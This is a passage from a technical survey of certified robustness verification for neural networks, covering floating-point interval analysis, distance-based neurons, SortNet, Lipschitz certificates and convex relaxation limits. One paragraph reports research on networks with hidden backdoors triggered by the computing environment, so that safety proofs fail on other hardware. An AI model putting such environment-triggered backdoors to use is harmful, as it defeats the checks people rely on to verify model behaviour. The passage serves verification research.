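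On a box where the rounded f ranges from z_p to z_q, the markers up to number p are fully on, those after q are off, and those in between take both values. The bounds are therefore exactly z_p and z_q, whereas in the construction over the real numbers they could be off by two slices at each end.

With the identity activation, the network consists only of additions and multiplications. Hwang and colleagues conclude that a program using only these two operations and constants, with no branches or loops, can reproduce any program that always halts and maps finite floats to finite or infinite ones. They also extend the exact interval bounds to all boxes of finite floats.

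### Robust classifiers

Suppose a classifier gives a single label throughout the box of radius δ around each input in a set D. By a corollary of the theorem, some network gives the same labels on D, and interval analysis proves that network robust with radius δ at every input in D. The proof uses one target function per class, equal to 1 on the boxes with that label and 0 elsewhere. On each box, interval analysis then returns exactly 1 for the right class and exactly 0 for the others.

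The set D has to leave out some inputs. If δ is at least as large as every gap between neighbouring floats, a classifier that was robust around every input would give all inputs the same label.

Hwang and colleagues explain the contrast with the impossibility theorems by the number of boxes a network must match, which is finite over floats but uncountable over the real numbers. Finiteness does make their theorem possible, but the impossibility does not depend on uncountability. The three-point theorem also holds for networks whose inputs and weights are rational numbers, which are countable, because its proof uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The proof requires exact arithmetic and another number between any two distinct numbers.

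### The size of the construction

Hwang and colleagues conclude from their theorem that there is no fundamental limit on what provably robust floating-point networks can express. The theorem gives no upper bound on the size of the network. Its sums run over every box inside each set S_i, and the number of possible boxes grows quickly with the number of bits in the format and the number of inputs. E5M2 in the next table is an 8-bit format with five exponent bits and two fraction bits.

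| | E5M2 | float32 |
|---|---|---|
| Floats in [-1, 1] | 121 | 2,130,706,433 |
| Boxes with one input | 7,381 | about 2.3 × 10^18 |
| Boxes with two inputs | 54,479,161 | about 5.2 × 10^36 |
| Boxes for a digit image (784 pixels) | about 4 × 10^3032 | about 10^14391 |

For the tent function 1 - |x| on [-1, 1] in E5M2, the construction as written uses 417,282 box markers, but eight are enough. The rounded function takes only eight positive values, and for each one, the inputs where the function is at least that value form a single interval. Such reductions are harder to find for functions of many input variables, as they were for the grid boxes over the real numbers.

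Most functions need a large network under any construction. With 121 values per pixel, there are about 10^1633 possible digit images. Assigning one of two labels to every image takes one bit per image, and an 8-bit weight stores eight bits, so most labelings need a network with roughly 10^1632 weights, even if it doesn't have to be verifiable. A useful classifier is far from an arbitrary labeling and may need far fewer weights, but the theorem gives no smaller bound for it.

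### The direction of rounding and the order of addition

Interval software usually rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the interval contains the exact result. Hwang and colleagues instead round both bounds to the nearest float, as the network does. Their bounds contain every output of the floating-point network, but may exclude outputs that the same network would produce in exact arithmetic.

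Their exactness depends on this choice. In the table of rounding steps, the input 0 becomes ω and then ω/2, which rounds to 0. With outward rounding, ω/2 becomes the interval [0, ω], and further rounds never shrink it to a single number, so interval analysis cannot separate 0 from ω. However, the two-neuron network for the three points stays completely provable with outward rounding.

The theorem also fixes the order of addition as left to right, which matters because floating-point addition is not associative. Suppose a final layer adds 1, 2^24 and -2^24, and then a bias of -0.5. When the terms are added from left to right, float32 rounds 1 + 2^24 to 2^24, so the output is -0.5. If the computer adds the two large terms first, the output is 0.5 and the label changes. An interval analysis that assumes the first order would confirm the wrong label for a machine that uses the second.

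Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that fast convolution methods give different outputs depending on the numerical optimisations used. They report that these differences are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that verifiers produce. The ONNX format, in which people exchange trained networks, does not record enough detail to determine which outputs a network will produce.

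An attacker can exploit the gap. In 2025, Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden backdoors triggered by the computing environment, such as its order of addition or its precision, rather than by a special input. A proof that assumes one environment may therefore not hold in another.

The danger is much smaller for ordinary networks, according to Murray's tests of a formally verified certifier in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026). The certifier bounds how fast a network's output can change, without using intervals, and assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic. On three float32 image classifiers, Murray found false certificates at radii between about 4 × 10^-8 and 2 × 10^-6. He found none for certified test images at the radii normally used for these models.

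He then altered the digit classifier by adding a million to every neuron in its last hidden layer and adjusting the output layer to cancel the change. The classifier's accuracy fell only slightly, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of the certified images, a search found another image within the certified radius that the float32 network labelled differently.

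A verifier can account for rounding by allowing for the largest error that any order of addition could cause. Murray does this in his own certifier, and he also measured how rounding allowances affect GPUPoly, which bounds neurons with linear functions. In float64, the allowances did not reduce GPUPoly's certified accuracy. In float32, they reduced it from 97.09% to 90.46% on handwritten digits, and from 49.43% to 0.02% on pictures of clothing. Such allowances would also stop the rounding steps of Hwang and colleagues from working, because those steps require the result of every rounding to be known exactly.

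A later theorem partly removes the dependence on a fixed order of addition. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*, prove that for any given order and any function on a wide range of floats, some four-layer network reproduces the function. This holds for most common activations, even when the computer evaluates them slightly inaccurately. The network may depend on the order, and the theorem concerns outputs at single inputs, not interval bounds on boxes.

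## Operations that avoid the limit

Rounding avoids the limit in the three-point theorem only for the finite set of numbers a computer can represent. Over the real numbers, a network can avoid it by using operations other than ReLU. The theorem's proof relies on ReLU acting on one neuron at a time and never decreasing as its input grows, and on interval analysis bounding the terms of each sum separately.

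If a continuous activation never decreases and has the same value at -1 and 1, it also has that value everywhere in between. The induction relies on this because it requires a box that lies strictly between two inputs and has an interval output that still includes their common value. ReLU, the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent never decrease, so they meet this requirement. The absolute value fails it because |x| is 1 at both -1 and 1 but below 1 on every box strictly between them.

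### The absolute value as a single operation

The interval rule for the absolute value gives the exact range over an input interval [l, u]. If [l, u] contains zero, the range runs from 0 to the larger of -l and u. Otherwise, it runs between |l| and |u|.

With this rule, interval analysis of 1 - |x| on [-r, r] gives [0, r] for |x| and [1 - r, 1] for the output, which is exact. For r up to 2, it also gives the exact output interval, [-1 - r, -1 + r], on both [2 - r, 2 + r] and [-2 - r, -2 + r]. For every r below 1, the output interval is positive around 0 and negative around -2 and 2, so this one-neuron network is completely provable for the three points. The two-neuron ReLU network for the same function has a provable radius of only 1/2 at 0.

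Some standard operations have the same effect. GELU, a common smooth activation, falls to about -0.17 near -0.75 and then rises, so it equals -0.1 at two inputs, about -1.50 and -0.25. If we scale and shift x so that -1 and 1 map to these inputs, then -0.1 minus the GELU of the result is positive when x is between -1 and 1 and negative outside that range. A single GELU neuron with an exact interval rule is therefore also completely provable.

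Taking the maximum of two neurons, as max pooling does in image networks, also avoids the limit, even though the maximum never decreases when either input increases. Interval analysis of 1 - max(x, -x) on [-r, r] gives [1 - r, 1 + r]. The upper bound is too high, but verifying the label +1 requires only the lower bound.

The absolute value can handle longer rows of points as well. The function

||x| - 2| - 1

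has the values 1, -1, 1, -1, 1 at -4, -2, 0, 2 and 4. It uses x only once, so its interval bounds are exact on every box, and it is completely provable for all five points. Each further absolute value folds the line once more, so k of them are enough for 2^k + 1 alternating points.

Mirman and colleagues tried replacing ReLU with activations such as the absolute value. In preliminary experiments, for which they give no figures, this made networks no easier to train or to prove robust. They suspect that more general theorems relate the difficulty of finding a network to how well the analysis tracks relations between neurons. A simpler possible explanation is that the limit the absolute value avoids was not affecting training. Training usually targets one fixed radius, and the three-point theorem does not rule out ReLU networks at a fixed radius.

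### Neurons that measure distance

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, replaced the whole neuron instead of just the activation. Their neuron stores a point w and a number b, and computes

u(x) = max_i |x_i - w_i| + b.

The first term is the ℓ∞ distance between x and w, which is the largest absolute difference between their coordinates. The neuron needs no separate activation function because the formula is already nonlinear.

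If no input coordinate changes by more than r, no term |x_i - w_i| changes by more than r, and neither does their maximum. Every neuron in the first layer therefore changes by at most r. These neurons are the inputs to the second layer, so the same argument applies to it and to every later layer. A function with this property is called 1-Lipschitz. An ordinary neuron can change by as much as r times the sum of the absolute values of its weights, and these factors multiply from layer to layer.

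The gap between the two highest class scores gives a certificate. If the gap is m, changing each input by at most r can lower the highest score by at most r and raise any other by at most r, so the label stays the same for every r below m/2. Computing this radius takes one evaluation of the network. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) state the general rule in *Lipschitz Thinking*: if the scores can change at most L times as fast as the input, the certified radius is m/(2L) when the input change is measured by its largest coordinate and m/(√2 L) when it is measured by Euclidean distance.

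On these networks, interval analysis confirms every label that the margin rule confirms. A distance neuron uses each of its inputs once, so its interval bounds are exact on any box. If its inputs stay within r of their original values, so does its output. By induction, no interval in the network extends more than r from its neuron's original value, which is enough to confirm those labels.

In *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) build a two-layer network of this kind for any finite dataset. The first layer has one neuron per data point, which computes the distance from the input to that point. The second layer has one neuron per class, which stores a large number C for the points of its own class and 0 for the others. Its largest term is C minus the distance to the nearest point of its class. It then subtracts C, so the class's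 score is minus that distance and the network is a nearest-neighbour classifier.

For the points -2, 0 and 2 with C = 8, the distances from the input 0 are 2, 0 and 2. The score for the label +1 is |0 - 8| - 8 = 0, and the score for -1 is |2 - 8| - 8 = -2. The margin is 2, which certifies every radius below 1. The margins at -2 and 2 are also 2, so this network is completely provable.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a fundamental advantage over ordinary networks, for which they say interval analysis cannot achieve perfect certified robustness on three points at the radius r that separates them. However, their definition requires points with different labels to be more than 2r apart, so r is below 1 here, and a flat-topped ReLU network certifies all three points at any such radius. The advantage is that one distance network covers all these radii and needs only one hidden neuron per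 data point.

Distance networks can also approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded set to any accuracy, with layers no wider than the number of inputs plus two. The usual proof for ReLU networks adds up bumps, but adding can make slopes pile up. Zhang and colleagues instead take a maximum of pyramids. For a target function g and a grid of points z, they compute the largest value of

g(z) - (distance from x to z).

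No pyramid rises above g, because g falls no faster than the pyramid's sides. At x, the pyramid for the nearest grid point lies below g(x) by at most twice the distance from x to that point, so a finer grid gives a smaller error.

1-Lipschitz functions can still produce any two-class labeling. For any two-class classifier, the signed distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, is 1-Lipschitz. Its absolute value at each point is the robust radius there, so a function that approximates it gives certificates close to the best possible.

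### Training distance networks

Distance networks are hard to train well with gradient descent. The maximum depends on a single coordinate, so almost all derivatives are zero, and Zhang and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the parameters changed in a pass over the data. They therefore started training with a smoother distance, (Σ |x_i - w_i|^p)^(1/p) with p = 8, and gradually raised p to 1,000 before switching to the true maximum.

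In a follow-up paper, Zhang and colleagues found a flaw in this procedure. At p = 8, the outputs of the six-layer network can change up to about 568 times as fast as the inputs, so a large margin early in training does not mean a large certified radius. The loss penalised every training image whose margin was below a threshold, but only 1.62% of the images had reached that threshold by the end of training.

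The revised training procedure starts mainly with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and shifts towards a margin loss that ignores misclassified images. With the same architecture, it raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, from 33.30% to 40.06% at radius 8/255, where each colour value can change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. CIFAR-10 images with different labels are more than 0.2 apart, over three times the 16/255 needed for this radius, so there is a distance network that certifies every image in the dataset. The operations are therefore sufficient, and the remaining failures come from training and from generalising to new images.

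### Boolean functions and SortNet

An alternative is to keep ordinary neurons and limit their weights. If the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to at most 1, and the activation is 1-Lipschitz, the whole network is 1-Lipschitz and the margin rule applies. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* that such networks cannot represent some very simple classifiers with useful margins.

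The datasets consist of points whose d coordinates are all 0 or 1. Any two different points are 1 apart in ℓ∞ distance, so a nearest-neighbour classifier can certify a radius of 1/2. But for every non-constant Boolean function that depends only on how many inputs are 1, such as AND, OR or majority, there is a dataset on which no weight-limited network certifies a radius above 1/(2d). For a digit image with 784 pixels, this limit is about 0.0006.

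AND shows where the bound comes from. When all d inputs are 1, there are d ways to switch one input to 0. Across these switches, the sizes of the changes in a first-layer neuron add up to at most 1, because its absolute weights add up to at most 1. The activation cannot enlarge any change, and each neuron in the next layer takes another weighted sum whose absolute weights add up to at most 1. The total therefore stays at most 1 for every neuron, including both class scores.

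The changes in the difference between the two scores total at most 2, so some switch changes that difference by at most 2/d. That switch must reverse the label, so the margin is at most 1/d either before or after it, and half the margin is at most 1/(2d).

This argument covers the absolute value, so an activation that escapes the three-point theorem can still run into the Boolean limit. The reverse also happens. The ReLU network

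1 - 10 Σ ReLU(0.6 - x_i)

computes AND for any number of inputs, and interval analysis certifies it at radius 0.4. Around the all-ones point, every ReLU is off and the output is exactly 1. Around any other point, at least one input is at most 0.4, so the upper bound is at most -1. The weights are far above the limit that the margin rule needs, but interval analysis can use the fact that the neurons are off.

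Weight-limited networks also cannot approximate the maximum of d inputs on [0, 1]^d with an error below 1/2 - 1/(2d). For comparison, the constant 1/2 has an error of 1/2. For two inputs, the maximum equals (x + y)/2 + |x - y|/2. Each term obeys the weight limit, but adding them takes two weights of 1, which exceeds it.

A distance neuron computes the maximum directly if its stored coordinates all equal the same large negative number. According to Zhang and colleagues, two layers of distance neurons are enough to represent every Boolean function. An earlier design, MaxMin, sorts neurons in pairs but needs a depth at least proportional to d to do the same. In practice these networks had at most four layers, and one certified only 2% of handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset at radius 0.3.

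The 2022 paper's architecture, SortNet, combines the two ideas. Each neuron shifts its inputs, applies an activation, sorts the results from largest to smallest and takes a weighted sum, where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Sorting does not amplify perturbations, because if every number changes by at most r, the k-th largest also changes by at most r. If the activation is the absolute value and all the weight is on the largest result, the neuron is a distance neuron.

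Sorting thousands of numbers for every neuron is slow. The practical version uses the weights (1 - ρ), (1 - ρ)ρ, (1 - ρ)ρ² and so on, from the largest number down, for a fixed ρ between 0 and 1. In training, it avoids sorting by keeping each number with probability 1 - ρ, setting the others to zero and taking the maximum, which on average equals the weighted sum. For the numbers 4 and 2 with ρ = 1/2, the weighted sum is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. The training method gives 4 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which also averages 2.5.

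### Certified accuracy compared with ReLU networks

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports the best certified accuracies so far for ReLU networks trained with interval bounds, and names SortNet as the best 1-Lipschitz alternative. The perturbation radii have not changed since the first distance networks, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also uses them. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of photographs and ImageNet64 has 1,000.

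| Certified accuracy (%) | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | ImageNet64, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance network, first training method | 92.64 | 50.94 | 33.30 | – | – |
| Distance network, revised training | 93.20 | 54.12 | 40.06 | 11.04 | – |
| SortNet, best version | 93.40 | 56.94 | 40.39 | 18.18 | 9.54 |
| ReLU network, De Palma | – | 64.43 | 35.05 | 27.61 | 14.12 |

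SortNet's results at 2/255 and on the two larger datasets come from a hybrid in which a SortNet computes features and a small ordinary network classifies them. Each feature changes by at most the chosen radius, so interval analysis only has to handle the small network.

The new operations lead at the largest CIFAR-10 radius, 8/255, and trail at the smaller radii. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at 8/255. If they do, loose bounds at test time are not the cause. His verifier, which splits a problem into cases and can spend ten minutes on an image, certifies 35.05% of the test images. Attacks leave only 36.40% correctly classified, so better proofs could add at most 1.35 percentage points. SortNet certifies 40.39% with almost the same ordinary accuracy, about 55%, so the ReLU networks are less robust.

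### Corners and Euclidean distance

Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, identifies another obstacle for certificates that use Euclidean distance and a bound on the network's slope. Under such a certificate, points have the same certified radius exactly when they have the same margin. In a piecewise linear network, points with the same margin form straight segments or flat faces, but points at the same Euclidean distance from a corner form an arc.

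Leino's example is the function max(x, y), whose decision boundary has a right-angled corner at the origin. Its slope is at most 1, so the certified radius is the size of the output. At (0.8, 0.8) the certified radius is 0.8, but the nearest boundary point is the corner, 1.13 away. With d inputs, the true distance can be √d times the certified radius, or 28 times for a digit image. Leino also considers the cube of side ε next to the corner. The method certifies none of this cube at radius ε, although for ten inputs only about 0.25% of it is within ε of the corner.

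Slope certificates can be exact for any decision boundary that a Lipschitz function can produce, because the Euclidean distance to the boundary is also a Lipschitz function and gives the same labels. A piecewise linear network can approximate this distance function by rounding off the corners with many short segments. In Leino's two-dimensional experiment, two hidden neurons were enough for the ideal boundary, but certifying nearly all the points required 200. He proposes smooth activations as a remedy.

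This limit and the interval limit apply to different networks:

- On a line there are no corners. The slope of 1 - |x| is at most 1, so an exact slope bound certifies all three points at every radius below 1, even if the network uses ReLUs. (Multiplying the bounds of its two layers, as practical methods do, gives a slope of 2 and a certified radius of 1/2 at 0, the same as interval analysis.)
- For the largest coordinate change, the distance from (0.8, 0.8) to the boundary is exactly 0.8. Distance in this sense to a piecewise linear boundary is itself piecewise linear, so Leino's obstacle disappears.
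- The absolute value and the maximum avoid the interval limit but remain subject to Leino's, because they are piecewise linear. The sigmoid is smooth, which helps with corners, but it never decreases, so the three-point theorem still applies.

Extra capacity has not reliably fixed the problem in large networks. Leino warns that training rounds off corners only where training points need it, which may not help with new images. In *LipNeXt* (2026), slope-bounded networks with up to billions of parameters improved on earlier Euclidean results at nearly every radius tested. But with extra training data, larger versions gained ordinary accuracy and lost certified accuracy.

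## Whether tighter convex relaxations remove the limit

The operations in the previous section change the network to suit interval analysis. The alternative is to keep ReLU neurons and use bounds that account for how the neurons depend on each other. Most such methods are convex relaxations. They replace the set of joint values the neurons can take with a larger convex set, one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. Interval analysis uses a box, which is also convex, and is the loosest of the common convex relaxations.

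For points on a line, slightly tighter bounds are enough to remove both of Mirman and colleagues' limits. But with two inputs, a similar limit applies to every method that relaxes one neuron at a time.

### Triangles and lines

Suppose the input v of a ReLU neuron lies between l and u, and let y be its output. If l and u have the same sign, the neuron is stable: its output is always v or always 0, and there is nothing to relax. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable. The triangle relaxation then allows all pairs (v, y) with

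y ≥ 0, y ≥ v and y ≤ u(v - l)/(u - l).

The last line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The three lines enclose the smallest convex set that contains the graph. For l = -1 and u = 1, this triangle has area 1/2, while the rectangle from interval analysis has area 2.

Bounding the network's output now means minimising or maximising a linear function under linear constraints. Linear programming solvers can do this, but they are slow on large networks. DeepPoly and CROWN, two mathematically identical methods, avoid the solver by keeping the upper line and a single lower line, y ≥ λv, with a slope λ between 0 and 1. For a lower bound on the output, they replace each unstable neuron by its lower line if its weight is positive and by its upper line if its weight is negative. They work backwards from the output, layer by layer, until they have a linear function of the network's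 inputs, whose minimum over a box is at a corner. Every layer needs its own backward pass, so the time grows with the square of the number of layers.

For the tent network 1 - ReLU(x) - ReLU(-x) on [-r, r], the upper lines of the two neurons are (x + r)/2 and (-x + r)/2. The x terms cancel when the lines are added, leaving r, so the lower bound on the output is 1 - r, the true minimum. Interval analysis gives 1 - 2r because it allows both neurons to equal r at once. On boxes of radius below 1 around -2 and 2, both neurons are stable and the bounds are exact. This two-neuron network is therefore completely provable for the points -2, 0 and 2 with linear bounds, while no ReLU network is completely provable for them with interval analysis.

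The second tent network, -1 + ReLU(x + 2) - 2 ReLU(x), shows what DeepPoly and CROWN lose by keeping only one lower line. For r below 2, the methods give these bounds on [-r, r]:

| Method | 1 - ReLU(x) - ReLU(-x) | -1 + ReLU(x + 2) - 2 ReLU(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [1 - 2r, 1] | [1 - 3r, 1 + r] |
| Linear bounds, λ = 0 | [1 - r, 1] | [1 - r, 1 + r] |
| Linear bounds, λ = 1 | [1 - r, 1] | [1 - r, 1 + r] |
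| Triangle | [1 - r, 1] | [1 - r, 1] |
| True range | [1 - r, 1] | [1 - r, 1] |

A slope of 1/2 would make the upper bound for the second network exact as well. The lower bound, which decides whether the label +1 holds, is exact with any slope. Some verifiers search for good slopes by gradient ascent, as *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes.

Linear bounds also remove the limit for networks with one hidden layer. For Mirman and colleagues' sum of tents with 25 flips, interval analysis proves a radius of only about 0.020, because neurons whose kinks lie far from the box widen the bounds. These neurons are stable, so linear bounds treat them as exact linear functions of x, and their contributions cancel. Within a box of radius below 1 around a flip, the only kinks are at the flip itself, and the neurons with those kinks all bend the output in the same direction. Their upper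 lines therefore add up without loss, as in the tent network. The provable radius is at least 1 at every flip, regardless of the number of flips, and all the margins stay at 1.

### Exact bounds for functions of one input

In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader and colleagues asked which continuous piecewise linear functions on an interval have a ReLU network with exact bounds on every box. The table gives their answers and Mirman and colleagues' earlier result for interval bound propagation. "Yes" means every function of that kind has such a network.

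| Method | Monotone | Convex or concave | All piecewise linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no |
| Linear bounds with a fixed λ of 0 or 1 | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| Joint bounds on all neurons of a layer | yes | yes | yes |

The triangle relaxation works for convex functions because it stays exact when they are added. Over an interval, the smallest convex set containing the graph of a convex function has the function as its lower edge and the line between its endpoints as its upper edge. When two convex functions are added, their lower edges add up to the lower edge of the sum, and the same is true of the upper edges. The relaxation therefore gives exact bounds for a one-layer network that adds ReLUs with positive weights.

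The argument fails when the neurons bend the output in opposite directions. The function ReLU(x) - ReLU(x - 1) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there, but on [-1, 2] the triangle relaxation gives [-1/3, 4/3] instead of [0, 1]. Because this function is monotone, a different network, 1 - ReLU(1 - ReLU(x)), can compute it with exact bounds even using intervals. Baader and colleagues left the question open for functions that are neither monotone, convex, nor concave.

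Tighter relaxations also give exact bounds for more of the networks that encode the same function. A convex function with k kinks has 2^k one-layer networks with one neuron per kink and a linear term (1,024 for ten kinks), since each neuron can be active to the left or right of its kink. The triangle relaxation is exact for all of them. Baader and colleagues prove that with λ fixed at 0, only one network without a linear term has exact bounds. Each of its neurons is active on the side facing away from the function's minimum, and it has one extra neuron if the function has no flat stretch.

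The first tent network is the corresponding single network for the concave function 1 - |x|. Only the triangle relaxation bounds the second network exactly. Real verifiers have more freedom than this comparison allows, because they can choose λ separately for each neuron and each box.

### The maximum of two inputs

The good results for functions of one input don't extend to functions of two. The function max(x, y) is convex and never decreases in either input, so evaluating it at the lowest and highest corners of a box gives its exact range there. Yet Baader and colleagues prove that no ReLU network computes it with exact triangle bounds on every box. Intervals, DeepPoly and CROWN are looser than the triangle relaxation, so the result applies to them too.

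The obvious network for max(x, y) is y + ReLU(x - y). On the unit square, x - y ranges over [-1, 1], so the triangle relaxation bounds the neuron's output above by (x - y + 1)/2. Adding y gives (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 3/2 at the corner (1, 1), although the true maximum is 1. Interval analysis gives an upper bound of 2. The triangle relaxation relates the neuron's output only to the difference x - y, so it cannot use the fact that the output must be 0 when y = 1.

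To extend this failure to every network, the proof looks at a very small box:

- **Choosing the box.** A finite network has finitely many linear regions. Some point on the diagonal x = y therefore has a small square around it in which every neuron either is stable or switches exactly on the diagonal.
- **Merging neurons.** Inside that square, the input of every unstable neuron is a function of z = x - y alone. A weighted sum of such neurons equals γz + α ReLU(z) for some numbers γ and α, and the bounds for this single neuron are at least as tight as those for the sum.
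- **Removing layers.** Applying ReLU to an expression of the form γz + α ReLU(z) gives another expression of the same form. The whole network therefore shrinks, layer by layer, to a linear function plus α ReLU(x - y), without the bounds getting looser.
- **Comparing with the maximum.** The only such expression that equals max(x, y) is y + ReLU(x - y), whose upper bound on a square of side s is too high by s/2.

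As in the three-point theorem, the box depends on the network, and both the box and the error can be arbitrarily small. Baader and colleagues point out that the approximation theorem for intervals also holds for all tighter relaxations. A network can therefore approximate the maximum with triangle bounds arbitrarily close to its true range, but no network can compute the maximum with exact triangle bounds on every box. This limit applies to computing a given function, whereas the three-point theorem concerns labels, which many functions can produce.

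Replacing the input box with a disc does not make the triangle relaxation exact for the obvious network that computes the maximum of two inputs. On the disc of radius 1/2 centred at (1/2, 1/2), the network's largest output is still 1, but the relaxation gives an upper bound of about 1.21.

### Bounding several neurons together

Multi-neuron relaxations place linear constraints on groups of neurons. The simplest case where this tightens the bounds is Csendes's zero function, ReLU(x) - ReLU(x). On [-1, 1], triangle relaxations only narrow the interval bounds from [-1, 1] to [-1/2, 1/2], because they relax each neuron separately. A joint relaxation of both neurons includes the constraint that their outputs are equal, so it gives exactly 0.

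Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, show that multi-neuron relaxations can bound the maximum function exactly. Let c be the output of the neuron in y + ReLU(x - y), the network that computes the maximum of x and y. On the unit square, a joint relaxation of c with both inputs includes the constraint c ≤ 1 - y. The network's output is c + y, so its upper bound is exactly 1. The same reasoning gives exact bounds on every other box, and nesting the network extends the result to more inputs.

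For networks with one hidden layer, relaxing all the neurons jointly always gives exact bounds. The relaxation replaces the set of possible activations with its convex hull, the smallest convex set containing it. The output is a linear function of the activations, and a linear function reaches its minimum over a convex hull at one of the original points, so some input produces the computed minimum.

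With a second hidden layer, this argument fails. The convex hull of the first layer's activations can contain points that no input produces, and the next layer can have its minimum at one of them. Mao and colleagues' counterexample has a single input x in [-1, 1]. Written for an error of 1, it computes

u = ReLU(x + 1), v = ReLU(x), and then 2|u - 1| + |2v - 1|,

with two ReLUs for each absolute value. As x grows, the pair (u, v) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then turns towards (2, 1). The point (1, 1/2) lies halfway between the two ends of this path, so it belongs to the convex hull, and there the output is 0. On the path itself the output is never below 1. Even the tightest relaxation that handles one layer at a time therefore gives a lower bound of 0, which is the same as the interval bound.

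The theorem states that for every convex polytope of inputs larger than a point, and for every T, some ReLU network has a lower bound that is too low by at least T. If a network's lower bound is too low by 1, multiplying the network's output by T makes the error T.

A relaxation can also cover several consecutive layers. One that covers the whole network computes the convex hull of the network's input-output pairs, which gives exact bounds. Mao and colleagues prove that no smaller fixed share of the layers is enough. They separate the two parts of the counterexample with layers that pass on their inputs unchanged, adding enough of them that no group of consecutive layers within the allowed share includes both parts. If the two parts have three layers in total, a relaxation that covers 90% of the layers already fails at a depth of 40. They call this result the "universal convex barrier", extend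 it to the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, and have formalised the proofs in Lean.

The barrier is weaker than the three-point theorem in one respect. It says that some network has loose bounds, while the three-point theorem covers every network that could do the job. The function in the counterexample is in fact easy to bound. It equals 1 - 2x up to x = 0, stays at 1 until x = 1/2, and then equals 4x - 1. The network

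1 + 2 ReLU(-x) + 4 ReLU(x - 1/2)

computes the same function. Triangles give its exact range on [-1, 1], which is [1, 3], and interval analysis already gives the exact minimum.

### Changing the network or splitting the input

Mao and colleagues prove that one can always restore exact bounds by changing the network. Suppose the true minimum and maximum of the output y over a given input set are m and n. Their November 2026 version appends the clipping step

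m + ReLU(y - m) - ReLU(y - n),

which changes nothing on that input set, since y already lies between m and n. A joint relaxation of the two new neurons includes the constraint that their difference lies between 0 and n - m. The final bounds are then exactly m and n, however loose the earlier ones were.

This doesn't help anyone verify a network, because building the clipping step requires the very numbers that the verifier is supposed to find. Nor does it separate multi-neuron relaxations from simpler ones, although the abstract says that single-neuron relaxations cannot achieve this. For one fixed input set, intervals are enough if the two neurons come one after the other:

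n - ReLU(n - m - ReLU(y - m)).

This clipping works like the two-layer step for rows of flips, and interval analysis returns exactly [m, n]. Applied to y + ReLU(x - y), it gives the exact bounds [0, 1] on the unit square. On the smaller square [0, 1/2]², the bounds are still [0, 1], but the true range is [0, 1/2]. The impossibility theorem for the maximum requires one network to be exact on every box, while the clipping theorem allows a different network for each input set. Multi-neuron relaxations have a clear advantage for the maximum itself, because they give exact bounds on every box with a single network.

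Splitting the input set also restores exactness, without changing the network. If the set of values entering each hidden layer is convex for every piece of the input set, the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation is exact on each piece. The smallest of the pieces' lower bounds is then the true minimum. In the counterexample, splitting at x = 0 is enough because the path of (u, v) is straight on each side.

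For the three-point dataset, even interval analysis can verify the first tent network if the box is split once, at 0. Only one neuron is active on [-r, 0], and only the other is active on [0, r]. Interval analysis therefore gives exactly [1 - r, 1] on each half, which confirms the label at every radius below 1. The three-point theorem applies only when the analysis handles each box without splitting it.

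The number of pieces depends heavily on the relaxation. For the maximum of d inputs, Mao and colleagues show that joint bounds need no splitting, while triangles need 2^(d-1) pieces for exact bounds, or 512 for ten inputs. With intervals, no finite number of boxes makes the upper bound for two inputs exact, because a square piece of side s at the corner (1, 1) has an upper bound of 1 + s. Small enough pieces still bring the bound close enough to 1 to verify a specification that holds with some margin.

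### The barrier measured in 2019

Before these theorems appeared, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, measured how well the best single-neuron relaxation could verify trained networks. Many verifiers of the time used linear bounds looser than the triangle relaxation. Salman's team put them all into one framework and showed that none can beat the triangle relaxation solved exactly. If the triangle bounds were much better than the looser ones, faster solvers would be worth developing.

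To get the tightest triangle bounds, the team solved linear programs for the lower and upper bounds of every hidden neuron, and then for the output. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. The team compared the results with a fast method that computes linear bounds without a solver, with a gradient-based attack, and with an exact solver limited to one hour.

The table gives results on handwritten digits for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The attack column shows how many images the network misclassifies after the attack. The last three columns show how many images each method failed to certify.

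| Training | Radius | Ordinary error (%) | Attack (%) | Exact solver (%) | Triangle (%) | Fast linear bounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.05 | 20.37 | 48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| On attacked images | 0.03 | 1.53 | 4.17 | 5.78 | 10.04 | 13.40 |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 3.33 | 15.86 | 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| On linear bounds | 0.1 | 4.09 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |
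| On linear bounds | 0.3 | 39.22 | 57.29 | 59.85 | 60.17 | 66.85 |

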